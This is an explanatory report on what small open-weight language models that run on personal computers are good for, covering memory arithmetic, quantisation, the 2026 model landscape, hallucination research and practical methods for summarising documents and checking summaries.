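# What small open-weight language models are good for: summarising, extracting and reviewing versus writing code and papers

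## What a small open-weight model is and what it runs on

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can answer questions, condense documents or write software. Most people use large commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run on the provider's computers and are reached over the internet. A small open-weight model does the same kind of work on the user's own machine. Its developer publishes the trained model as a file that anyone can download, and the model is small enough to fit in the memory of a laptop or a single graphics card. As a rule of thumb, people who work with these small models trust them to shorten text but not to produce it.

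### Tokens, parameters and weights

Models handle text in short chunks called tokens, such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. In English a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a 3,000-word article comes to about 4,000 tokens. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 202,048, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's download page for a version for home computers. To write, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A 500-word answer takes about 650 rounds, which is why people give a model's speed in tokens per second.

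Each round is mostly multiplying the input by a very large collection of stored numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed. "27B" in a model's name means it has 27 billion parameters.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Muse Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders can run and modify it. But they couldn't rebuild the model, because Meta describes its training data only in outline, as a mixture of public material, third-party data and information from Meta's own products.

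The information in a model's answer can come from the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, or from the weights. What a model can recall from its weights is called parametric knowledge. If someone pastes in a contract and asks when it ends, the date is in the prompt. If someone asks which arguments a Python function takes and supplies no documentation, the answer has to come from the weights. Parametric knowledge stops at a cutoff date (4 January 2026 for Muse Glimmer, seven months before its release), and smaller models have less of it. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, which has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, beat the larger model on several coding and reasoning tests but did worse on factual knowledge. Two models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that extra size improves recall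 more dependably than it improves reasoning.

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, counting both the prompt and the answer. Muse Glimmer has a window of 131,072 tokens, or close to 100,000 English words. According to Alibaba's Qwen team, the 27B model in its Qwen 3.8 series has a window twice that size, at 262,144 tokens.

### What counts as small

Small language models have no agreed size limit. A common definition is under 40 billion parameters. KDnuggets' *What Can I Actually Do with a Small Language Model?*, a practitioner's guide, uses the term for models of 8 billion or fewer, roughly the most that ordinary hardware can manage. Some research papers use it for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and others for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion at a time. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary laptop,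 and is small only compared with its larger sibling.

Many current laptop models have the 30B-with-3B design, which is called mixture-of-experts. A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the active parameters, often a tenth or less of the total. Model names usually give both numbers. For example, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B has 26 billion parameters in total and 4 billion active. All 26 billion still have to be in memory, as Google notes in its documentation, because the next token may need different experts. The total therefore determines whether a model fits on a machine, and the active count has more to do with how fast it runs.

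In this report, a small model is one that runs on a single personal computer, which at present means up to about 40 billion parameters in total. A 2B model and a 27B model both qualify but behave very differently, so "small" means little without a parameter count.

### The memory calculation

The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision a 9B model needs 18 GB and a 27B model 54 GB, which rules out most laptops. Quantisation gets round this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group, which lets the 16 steps cover whatever range that group happens to span. At 4 bits:

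- 9B: 9 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 GB
- 27B: 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB

Real files are larger than the rule predicts. Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, including about 1.8 billion in a separate component for images. The other 27.8 billion should take 13.9 GB at 4 bits, but Meta's smallest file is 16.8 GB, or about 4.8 bits per parameter. The scaling factors take space, and the usual "4-bit" formats keep some of the weights at higher precision. Google's figures for the 12B, 26B and 31B Gemma 4 models are 11 to 13 percent above the rule, though they include an allowance for other things the program loads. Counting 5 bits per parameter instead of 4 is safer, and gives 5.6 GB for the 9B model and 16.9 GB for the 27B.

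The context also takes up memory. The program stores intermediate results for each token it has handled, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new one. This store is called the KV cache, and its size per token varies a great deal between models. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives 52 KiB per token for Muse Glimmer, 64 KiB for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B (a KiB is 1,024 bytes).

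The Qwen figure can be reproduced from the layout that Qwen publishes for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. For every token, 16 of its 64 layers store a key and a value for each of 4 attention heads. Each key or value is 256 numbers long, at 2 bytes per number, so a token takes 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer, or 64 KiB over the 16 layers. The other 48 layers keep a state of fixed size. A context of 32,768 tokens, around 24,000 words, takes about 2.1 GB. Filling the whole 262,144-token window takes about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights.

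The Gemma figure overstates memory use for long prompts. Raschka's ratios count every layer, but most layers in both Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer use only a short stretch of recent text, so their memory use stops growing once the prompt is longer than that. In Muse Glimmer, three-quarters of the layers use only the last 2,048 tokens, so each token beyond that adds 13 KiB instead of 52 KiB.

With 2.1 GB for context, the 27B model needs about 16 GB by the plain rule and 19 GB at 5 bits, so it fits on a graphics card with 24 GB or a laptop with 32 GB. With the same allowance for context, the 9B model needs between 6.5 and 8 GB and fits on an ordinary 16 GB laptop.

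Meta reports that the rounding reduces quality by an average of 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks for its 16.8 GB file and by 0.2% for a 19.7 GB one. Meta measured these losses itself, and an average can hide a larger drop on one kind of task. Google also offers versions of Gemma 4 whose training included simulated rounding, so that the model learned to compensate for it.

### The models available at the end of 2026

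New small open-weight models come out every few months. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* dates the Qwen 3.5 series to February, with Qwen 3.6 after it. Google released the first four sizes of Gemma 4 in April, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the fifth on 3 June. Muse Glimmer followed on 10 August and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* compares the latter with Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the series, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In November Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, which *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes in some detail. The newest model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on 4 December.

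| Model | Release (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights in memory at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | April | 2B "effective" | all | 2.9 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | April | 4B "effective" | all | 4.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | June | 12B | all | 6.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | April | 26B | 4B | 14.4 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | April | 31B | all | 17.5 GB |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | August | 29.6B | all | 16.8 GB |
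| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27B | all | 13.5 GB (by the rule) |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November | 26.4B | 3.4B | about 20 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December | 35B | 3B | 17.5 GB (by the rule) |

The "effective" parameter counts of the two smallest Gemma models leave out some large lookup tables, so E2B needs nearly three times the memory that 2 billion parameters would suggest. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting the repeats. Its developers trained most of the weights in a 4-bit format from the start, so those weights lose nothing in a later conversion.

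The small end of the table should also include Olmicro, a family of small base models (models that continue text and have had no training to follow instructions) from the Allen Institute for AI. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) covered the release on 1 December. At the large end, Edge0 (2026) released a 145-billion-parameter model in November and reports running it on a laptop in 29 GB of memory. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, so either the file stores its weights at far lower precision than 4 bits or the program keeps part of the model out of memory. If others can reproduce this, a limit of 40 billion parameters will soon be too low.

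### Reasons to run a model locally, and what gets in the way

Privacy is usually the first reason to run a model locally. Some data, such as clinical notes, personnel files or documents under legal privilege, is not allowed to leave the building, and KDnuggets observes that the only alternative to a small model for such data is no model. Oberoi (2026) points out in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* that a local model also works without an internet connection. Thinking Machines demonstrated this by having Inkling 2 Mini write a playable flight simulator on a MacBook in airplane mode.

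A provider's fee per document is trivial for forty documents but may be prohibitive for four hundred thousand. A local model has no such fee, although the hardware and electricity still cost money. KDnuggets also cites response time, since for tiny jobs that a person triggers dozens of times an hour, a reply within a few hundred milliseconds is preferable to a better one after two seconds.

A dense model can be slow on longer jobs because it has to read all its weights from memory for each token. Meta measured Muse Glimmer at 23.7 tokens per second on a MacBook with an M4 Max chip, which at 16.8 GB per token means reading nearly 400 GB every second. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, a top-end consumer graphics card, it reached 74.9. These rates would suit conversation if the model answered directly, but Muse Glimmer always writes out its reasoning first. Users can shorten the reasoning but can't switch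 it off. Five thousand tokens of reasoning take about three and a half minutes on the MacBook. Meta supplies a small companion model that predicts 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check, which raises the speed to 37.8 tokens per second on the MacBook and 233.4 on the RTX 5090. A mixture-of-experts model reads far less per token, which explains much of its appeal on laptops.

The memory in a laptop also has to hold the operating system, the browser and whatever else is open. Google aims Gemma 4 12B at machines with at least 16 GB (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*), and its 6.7 GB of weights leave room for those programs, but a 27B model on the same machine doesn't. The usual programs for running models can move part of a model from the graphics card to slower main memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

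The advertised context window deserves the most suspicion because there is no visible sign when it fails. A KDnuggets guide warns that models can become unreliable, sometimes abruptly, at 40% of the stated window, which would be about 52,000 tokens for Muse Glimmer and 105,000 for Qwen3.8-27B. The guide gives no measurements to support that figure, so it is better treated as a rough warning.

Settings can shrink the context window further. Muse Glimmer runs in llama.cpp, a free program that underlies most tools for local models, and its server divides the context among simultaneous requests. Meta's sample command asks for 131,072 tokens and four parallel requests, which leaves each request 32,768. If the model's reasoning uses up those tokens, the user gets no answer and no error message. Meta warns that anyone testing the model this way will record a wrong answer when the model only ran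 out of room. It recommends asking for 524,288 tokens in total, which takes a few more gigabytes of memory.

### Reductive and generative tasks

In a reductive task, the answer is contained in the supplied text and is shorter than that text. Summarising a report and pulling the dates and amounts out of an invoice are both reductive. In a generative task, the model must supply content that the input doesn't contain, such as a program written from a one-line request or a paper on a given topic. Practitioners usually count reviewing as reductive, though it fits less well because a reviewer may need to know things that the document leaves out.

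As a rule of thumb, small models are reliable at reductive tasks, such as summarising, and unreliable at generative ones, such as writing code. In a KDnuggets guide's version of this rule, small models suit tasks where the input contains the needed information and are the wrong tool for tasks that depend on facts stored in the model's weights. According to the guide, the gap between small models and the largest ones is widest in hard mathematics and complex code.

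This claim is based on experience, and the makers of the models in the table would dispute the part about coding. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Thinking Machines all promote their models for coding, and Qwen reports a higher score for its 27B model than for Claude Opus 4.6 on one coding benchmark. Both sides could be right, since KDnuggets is describing models with eight billion parameters or fewer, while the strongest coding claims are about models with 26 billion or more.

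## How to tell whether a task suits a small model

The rule of thumb goes by whether a task shortens text or produces it, but length isn't what makes a task hard. A letter written from one row of a spreadsheet is longer than the row, yet every fact in it can come from the row. The answer to "when did this museum open?" is a single number, and a small model will often get it wrong. Four questions come closer to the causes:

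- Is the answer in the input, or must the model recall it?
- How many steps must all be right?
- How narrow is the set of acceptable outputs?
- How cheaply can a person or a program see an error?

### What the model has to recall

Nobody can work out the year a particular museum opened from other facts. A model can recall the date only if it stored it during training, and its parameters have limited room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By contrast, better training can improve skills such as parsing a sentence or following an instruction without adding parameters.

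Li assembled 1,400 factual questions and sorted them into tiers by obscurity, from questions a 0.5B model could answer to questions Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, a 27B model would score about 13 points above a 4B model and 28 points below the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. Qwen4-35B-A3B should therefore recall facts more like a 35B model than a 3B one.

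Newer models did no better at a given size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. General ability improved much faster over the same period. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on the testing firm's composite index in April. But on the firm's recall test, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, the 27B model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. By August, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), the next 27B model scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. That composite score doesn't show that the 27B model remembers as much as GLM-5.2.

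Obscurity matters alongside size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the results against bibliographic databases. Llama's 8B model produced fully correct references 30% of the time, and for another 42% the checker couldn't confirm that the work existed. At 405B the figures were 72% and 13%. The 8B model's correct references were to famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B model. Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 dense models:

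quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a 27B model, the formula gives 0.42 on a topic with a million works and 0.16 on a topic with a thousand. These numbers are rough, because the formula explains about 60% of the variation and covers only references. The pattern probably carries over to programming, where a small model's training data contains far more examples of Python's standard library than of a niche package. Invented packages and outdated calls are similar failures of recall.

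Putting the answer in the prompt helps small models most. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared language skill, answering from supplied facts and answering from memory, and reports that large models scored about twice as high as small ones only when answering from memory. In *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested three sizes of the tiny open model nanochat, adding a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

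### Right answers, and wrong ones in place of "I don't know"

Two models with the same recall can differ enormously in how often they mislead. The recall test from Artificial Analysis separates the two things. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 expert-level questions from fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. If c answers are correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a are abstentions, then

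accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The second number leaves out the correct answers. It gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so hallucination here means a false statement about the world. Figures on the first version of the test, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, make it possible to work out what happened to every question:

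| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 38% | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13% | 70% | 18% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15% | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21% | 63% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 31% | 61% | 8% | 89% |

In the Qwen rows, accuracy rises with model size, but the hallucination rate stays flat or gets worse. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B have equally low accuracy, but Gemma gave wrong answers to nearly all the remaining questions, while Llama mostly did not.

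Training seems to make much of that difference. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* gives the developer's figures for LFM2.5-8B-A1B and the previous version, which has the same number of parameters. Accuracy rose from 7.3% to 8.7%, while the share of missed questions on which the model avoided giving a false answer rose from 7% to 63%. In the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 1.7B model called LFM3 has a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest of any model.

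*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It asked 27 models about features added to Minecraft after their training data ended. Larger models answered the answerable questions better, but there was no significant link between models' size and their acknowledging gaps in their knowledge. When asked about copper horse armour, which gives 4 armour points, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0.

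A model that declines most questions can still get the rest wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave OLMo 3 200 short factual questions from the SimpleQA Verified test, of which it normally got 6% right. When the instructions set a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the model declined 88% of the questions and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

The most alarming error rates for small models need careful reading. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about events such as sports finals and film prizes to ten models of 7B to 32B, 150 times each. Between 66% (Phi-4, 14B) and 88% (Mistral, 7B) of the answers contained something false. But these were base models, not trained to follow instructions, run at 4 bits and prompted for extensive answers with added detail. The researchers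 also kept only questions for which a model produced at least five right and five wrong answers, which excluded any question a model always got right. The results still show that a model can have learned a fact and get it wrong most of the time. Size was a poor guide here too: Gemma 2 27B gave false answers more often (86%) than SOLAR 10.7B (73%).

### Steps that must all be right

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and a single failure spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is qⁿ. For a hundred steps:

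0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A model that gets 99% of steps right fails nearly two out of three 100-step tasks if any mistake ruins the task. If a model gets each step right independently with probability q, the longest task it can finish with probability s has ln s ÷ ln q steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at q = 0.99 and 693 at q = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this that once a model is fairly reliable, a small gain per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish.

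The number n counts the parts that must all be right for the output to be usable, not the length of the output. If a model copies 40 fields from an invoice with 99% accuracy on each, it gets the whole invoice right only 67% of the time. But most of the remaining invoices have just one bad field, and the other 39 may still be usable. In a 40-line program, one bad line can stop the other 39 from running.

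The formula assumes that steps are independent, which isn't true of real work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it. One mistake often leads to others, since it becomes part of the text the model reads next. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) followed models through long decision-making tasks and found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Larger open models were more reliable per step, but the correlation with size was modest (0.36).

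A small model is more likely to complete a long task if it can test each step and retry the ones that fail. By the formula, a task of 20 steps at q = 0.9 succeeds 12% of the time. If a test catches every wrong step and the model gets three tries at each, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time. The 98% is optimistic because it assumes a perfect test and independent tries. If a step fails because the model never learned the name of a function, the second and third tries will probably fail too, unless the error message supplies the name.

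A 27B model that can run its code against a test suite is doing a rather different task from one that answers once. This is one reason to doubt that "small models can't write code" applies equally to both.

### How narrow the target is

Small errors matter more when a task has few correct outputs. If a model picks a slightly odd word in a birthday message, the message is usually still acceptable. But a shell command that renames a folder of photos may have only a handful of correct forms, and one wrong character makes it incorrect.

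Software such as llama.cpp can limit a model's choices by enforcing a grammar. Before the model picks each token, the software discards any that would break the required format. If a task allows five labels, the model can't return a sixth, but it can still return the wrong one, and it has to return one of the five even when none fits.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when none of the choices is correct, using questions about supplied passages. Each group of questions shared a pool of answers, and the test removed two out of every five answers, so some questions had no correct choice left. Seven of the eight open-weight models, at sizes from 7B to 120B, still picked an answer for 87% to 100% of those questions. Listing "none" as an option reduced false answers for every model tested, but ten of the eleven models then also declined more questions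 that did have an answer. For someone sorting complaints into five categories, a sixth called "none of these" is probably still worth adding.

### How soon an error shows

A program can easily check some outputs, such as whether a JSON file parses or a function passes its tests. A wrong date in a summary is harder to catch, because a person has to find the sentence it came from. The worst errors look like correct answers. In the reference test, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Anyone reading the whole batch would notice the repetition, but a reader with only one reference would see an ordinary citation and have to look it up.

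A task is also better suited to a small model when the person receiving the output can spot mistakes. If the model denies that copper horse armour exists, a player who has some in their inventory will notice the error at once, but a program might store the wrong answer in a database.

It is easy to ask a local model the same question several times, and comparing the answers can help. Ricco and colleagues found that correct answers to a question resemble one another more than wrong ones do. The difference was small, though, with a right and a wrong answer on average only 13% further apart than two answers of the same kind. To sort the answers to a question reliably, the researchers needed 30 to 50 that a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already marked right or wrong. Anyone with access to such a model could ask it the question instead. Disagreement between repeated answers is a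 good warning that the small model may be unreliable on a task, but agreement is much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

When there is no quick way to check the output, someone has to read the source, and for a long document that can take more time than the model saved.

### Tasks that cross the line

Reductive tasks usually do well on all four questions. The facts are in the input, one bad sentence leaves the others intact, many different summaries would be acceptable, and a reader can check the output against the source. Writing a program or a paper usually does badly on at least two of them. "Reductive versus generative" works as a rule because these properties tend to occur together, but it misleads when a task has only some of them.

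| Task | Facts in the input? | Steps that must all be right | Acceptable outputs | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a settings file from JSON to YAML | yes | many, all easy | few | load both files and compare |
| Writing a regular expression | the goal is, the syntax isn't | a few dozen characters | few | run it on examples |
| Drafting a letter from a database record | yes | a handful of values | very many | search for each value, then read it |
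| Summarising a paper and judging its importance | only partly | few | many | none within the paper |

Converting a file from one format to another adds no new information, but it isn't reductive, because the output is as long as the input. Length is a risk, since a model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time will convert a 500-line file perfectly only 61% of the time. Some values are also easy to get wrong, such as the country code NO for Norway, which many YAML readers interpret as "false" unless it is in quotation marks. A short script can catch such errors by loading both files and comparing the values, and an ordinary converter avoids most of them without any model. Translating a program from one language to another is much harder for a small model. The model has to recall the target language's libraries, and checking that the two programs match requires tests rather than a simple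 comparison.

A regular expression is a pattern for finding text, such as every date in a document. Writing one is a generative task, since someone describes the goal and the model supplies the pattern. The model has to get the syntax from its weights, but the syntax is common enough that even a small model should have seen plenty of it. There is little room for error, and Python and JavaScript even use different notations for naming part of a match. The task can still suit a small model because testing a pattern takes seconds, provided the examples include strings that should fail. For instance, a pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits separated by hyphens matches dates such as 2026-12-05, but it also accepts 2026-99-99.

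When a small model writes a letter, the risk is that it adds something it wasn't given. A customer's name, an overdue amount and a due date are all the facts it needs for a payment reminder, and it can phrase them in many acceptable ways. A script can confirm that the name, amount and date appear unchanged, but it can't easily spot an extra sentence that offers 14 days' grace or mentions a phone call that never took place. Somebody has to read each letter to catch that, which is tedious for a thousand letters. If the model instead writes a single template and a program fills in the values, somebody only has to read one page.

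Summarising is the standard example of a reductive task, but it can still fail on the first question. Suppose a paper reports that a new method scores 71% on a benchmark, and the reader wants to know whether that is good. The answer depends on other methods' scores, which the paper may not give. If the model writes "a substantial improvement on earlier work", it may have taken the phrase from the paper or generated it from its weights, and the reader can't tell which from the summary alone. Checking the summary against the paper won't turn up anything that contradicts the claim.

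The remedy is to supply the missing background, such as the results tables of two or three competing papers, but more text isn't always better. Thakur and colleagues found that five retrieved passages made models more likely to acknowledge a gap in 38 of 40 set-ups, but ten passages made them less likely to do so than five did. If the right comparison isn't available, it is safer to ask the model only for what the paper reports and leave the judgement to someone who knows the field.

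## Summarising documents

Summarising is one of the most reductive real tasks when the user asks only what a document reports and leaves someone else to judge its importance. Small models summarise short news articles well, and long or technical documents less well. Their accuracy is hard to measure, because two automatic checks of the same model can give error rates that differ by a factor of five.

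### Setting up the job

The first thing to check is that the model receives the whole text. If a server allows 32,768 tokens per request, the instructions take about 300, a 400-word summary takes about 530, and a model that reasons first may use another 5,000. That leaves room for a document of roughly 20,000 words. Staying well below that length is safer, because models can become unreliable long before the context window is full. Some programs for local models drop the start of an overlong prompt without warning, and the model then writes a confident summary of what remains. A quick test is to ask the model to copy out the document's first and last sentences.

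The instructions should fix the length and the purpose. For a contract, they might read:

> Summarise the contract below in at most 150 words for a manager who must decide this week whether to renew it. Give the end date, the yearly price, the notice period and any penalty for leaving early. If the contract doesn't contain one of these, write "not stated". Use only the text below. After each sentence, copy word for word the passage that supports it.

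Naming the decision the reader has to make shows the model what to keep, and listing the items lets the reader quickly see if one is missing. Allowing "Not stated" as an answer gives the model an alternative to inventing a notice period.

Small models often miss a length limit. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) tested open models of 8B or smaller in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*. With a limit of about 100 words, the summaries ranged from one word to 904. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept closer to the limit than smaller ones. A script can count the words and prompt the model again if the summary misses the limit.

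The copied passages matter most because they make the summary easier to check. A script can search the document for each passage, ignoring differences in spacing. If it can't find one, the model made it up or altered it. A genuine passage may still not support the summary sentence before it, so somebody has to compare the two, but for a ten-sentence summary of a forty-page contract, that means reading ten pairs of sentences instead of the whole contract.

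If a document doesn't fit in the model's context window, the model has to summarise it in pieces. Section headings are the best places to cut, since a cut in the middle of an argument can separate a claim from its conditions. Each piece should start with the document's title and the section heading, to make clear what "the company" or "this method" refers to. The model summarises each piece, then receives all the part-summaries in order and merges them into one. If the supporting passages are kept with the part-summaries, the reader can trace a sentence in the final version back to the original.

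For a narrow question, it is safer to have the model copy out the relevant passages from each piece and then summarise them together, because the text is then reworded only once.

### The errors and how they show

An unsupported statement has no basis in the source, though it may still be true. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annotators of FaithBench, a collection of summaries checked by hand, labelled unwanted additions separately from "benign" ones, which general knowledge supports but the article doesn't contain. Unsupported statements are the easiest errors to catch by having the model copy supporting passages from the source, because it has nothing relevant to copy.

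Wrong attribution is harder to spot, since all the names and facts are in the source. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes a chat in which Pam asks Robert to collect balloons for a birthday. Robert agrees and asks her to text him the shop's address. In one model's summary, Robert helps by providing the address.

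A summary that drops a qualification makes the claim stronger than it was in the source. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, Grok-3, a large commercial model, summarised a news report about a fire at a chemical plant. The article described the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary called it carcinogenic. The article mentioned no reports of casualties or leaks from an earlier explosion, and the summary stated that there were none. The lost words are usually small, such as "reportedly", "up to" or "in mice", so it helps to look for them in the copied passage and then check that they are still in the sentence.

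Omission leaves no trace in the summary at all. Only a list of required items, or the source itself, will reveal it.

Summaries drift from the source when a model merges summaries of its separate parts. Suppose chapter 2 of a report describes a pilot scheme that cut waiting times at two hospitals, and chapter 6 mentions that the organisation runs nine. Even if both part-summaries are correct, the merged summary may credit the scheme with shorter waits at all nine. The model that does the merging never sees the original chapters. If a part-summary has dropped a "reportedly", the final summary can match the part-summaries and still be wrong about the document, so it has to be checked against the original text.

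### Vectara's leaderboard

People are the best judges of faithfulness, but they are slow and expensive, so most published rates come from automatic detectors. The best known are on the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a business's own documents. Hallucination here means a statement that the source doesn't support, whether or not it is true. The test has four steps:

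1. The model under test receives an article and a fixed prompt. The prompt tells it to use only the passage, to infer nothing and to stay under 20% of the original length.
2. A small classifier called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) reads the article and the summary and returns a score between 0 and 1.
3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The hallucination rate is the share of such summaries among the articles that the model actually summarised.

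The prompt also lets the model decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara reports the answer rate separately, because a model could improve its score by declining to summarise difficult articles.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* originally tested models on 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, with a median length of about 217 words according to Tamber and colleagues. Its results as of August 2025 cover the 831 documents that every model summarised, and the best models had similar scores. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words) from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes slightly more than half of them as high complexity, including a chip manual's account of which pins select the boot mode. Hallucination rates rose with both length and complexity.

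Old and new figures are easy to mix up. A copy of the leaderboard dated March 2026 lists error rates of 3.7% for Phi-4 (14B), 4.4% for Gemma 3 12B and 4.8% for Qwen3 8B. These must come from the new set, because Vectara gave the same models 4.7%, 2.8% and 3.0% on the old one. The error rates for Gemma and Qwen were about 60% higher on the harder articles.

Phi-4 seems to have improved, but it answered every time on the old set and only 80.7% of the time in the March figures. Its context window holds only 16,000 tokens, which may explain some of the missing answers. The detector passed 96.3% of the summaries it did produce, so Phi-4 produced a passing summary for 78% of the articles (0.807 × 0.963).

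The frontier models of late 2025 did worse. When Vectara launched the new set, it reported rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and the rate for IBM's open-weight Granite 4 was slightly higher.

On this measure, an 8B model on a laptop beat the most capable models of its time, but that doesn't show it summarises better. The rate is the share of summaries that contain an error, and a longer summary has more room for one. In Vectara's August 2025 figures, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 4.5% with summaries averaging 116 words, and Gemma 3 12B had 2.8% with 70 words. Per hundred words, the rates are 3.9% and 4.0%. Length doesn't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 1.4% with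 96 words.

Reasoning doesn't always hurt either. On the old set, OpenAI's o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% at its highest reasoning setting. But QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, had a rate of 16.1% and wrote 202 words on average, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B had 3.0% with 68 words. Vectara ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. If a model offers the same switch, it is worth comparing its summaries with reasoning on and off.

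### What the detector misses

The strongest evidence against taking these rates literally comes from Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara. They compared detectors with human labels on four collections of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The open version of HHEM scored between 64% and 77% on three of the collections and 52.6% on FaithBench. The FaithBench figure is somewhat unfair to HHEM because that collection consists of articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may do better.

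Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason. HHEM gives the whole summary one score, which stays high when nine sentences are right and one is wrong. On a test set where the hallucinated summaries were already known, HHEM caught only 32% of them. Scoring each summary in segments, and rejecting it if any segment scored low, raised that to 54%, but the share of faithful summaries that passed fell from 79% to 69%.

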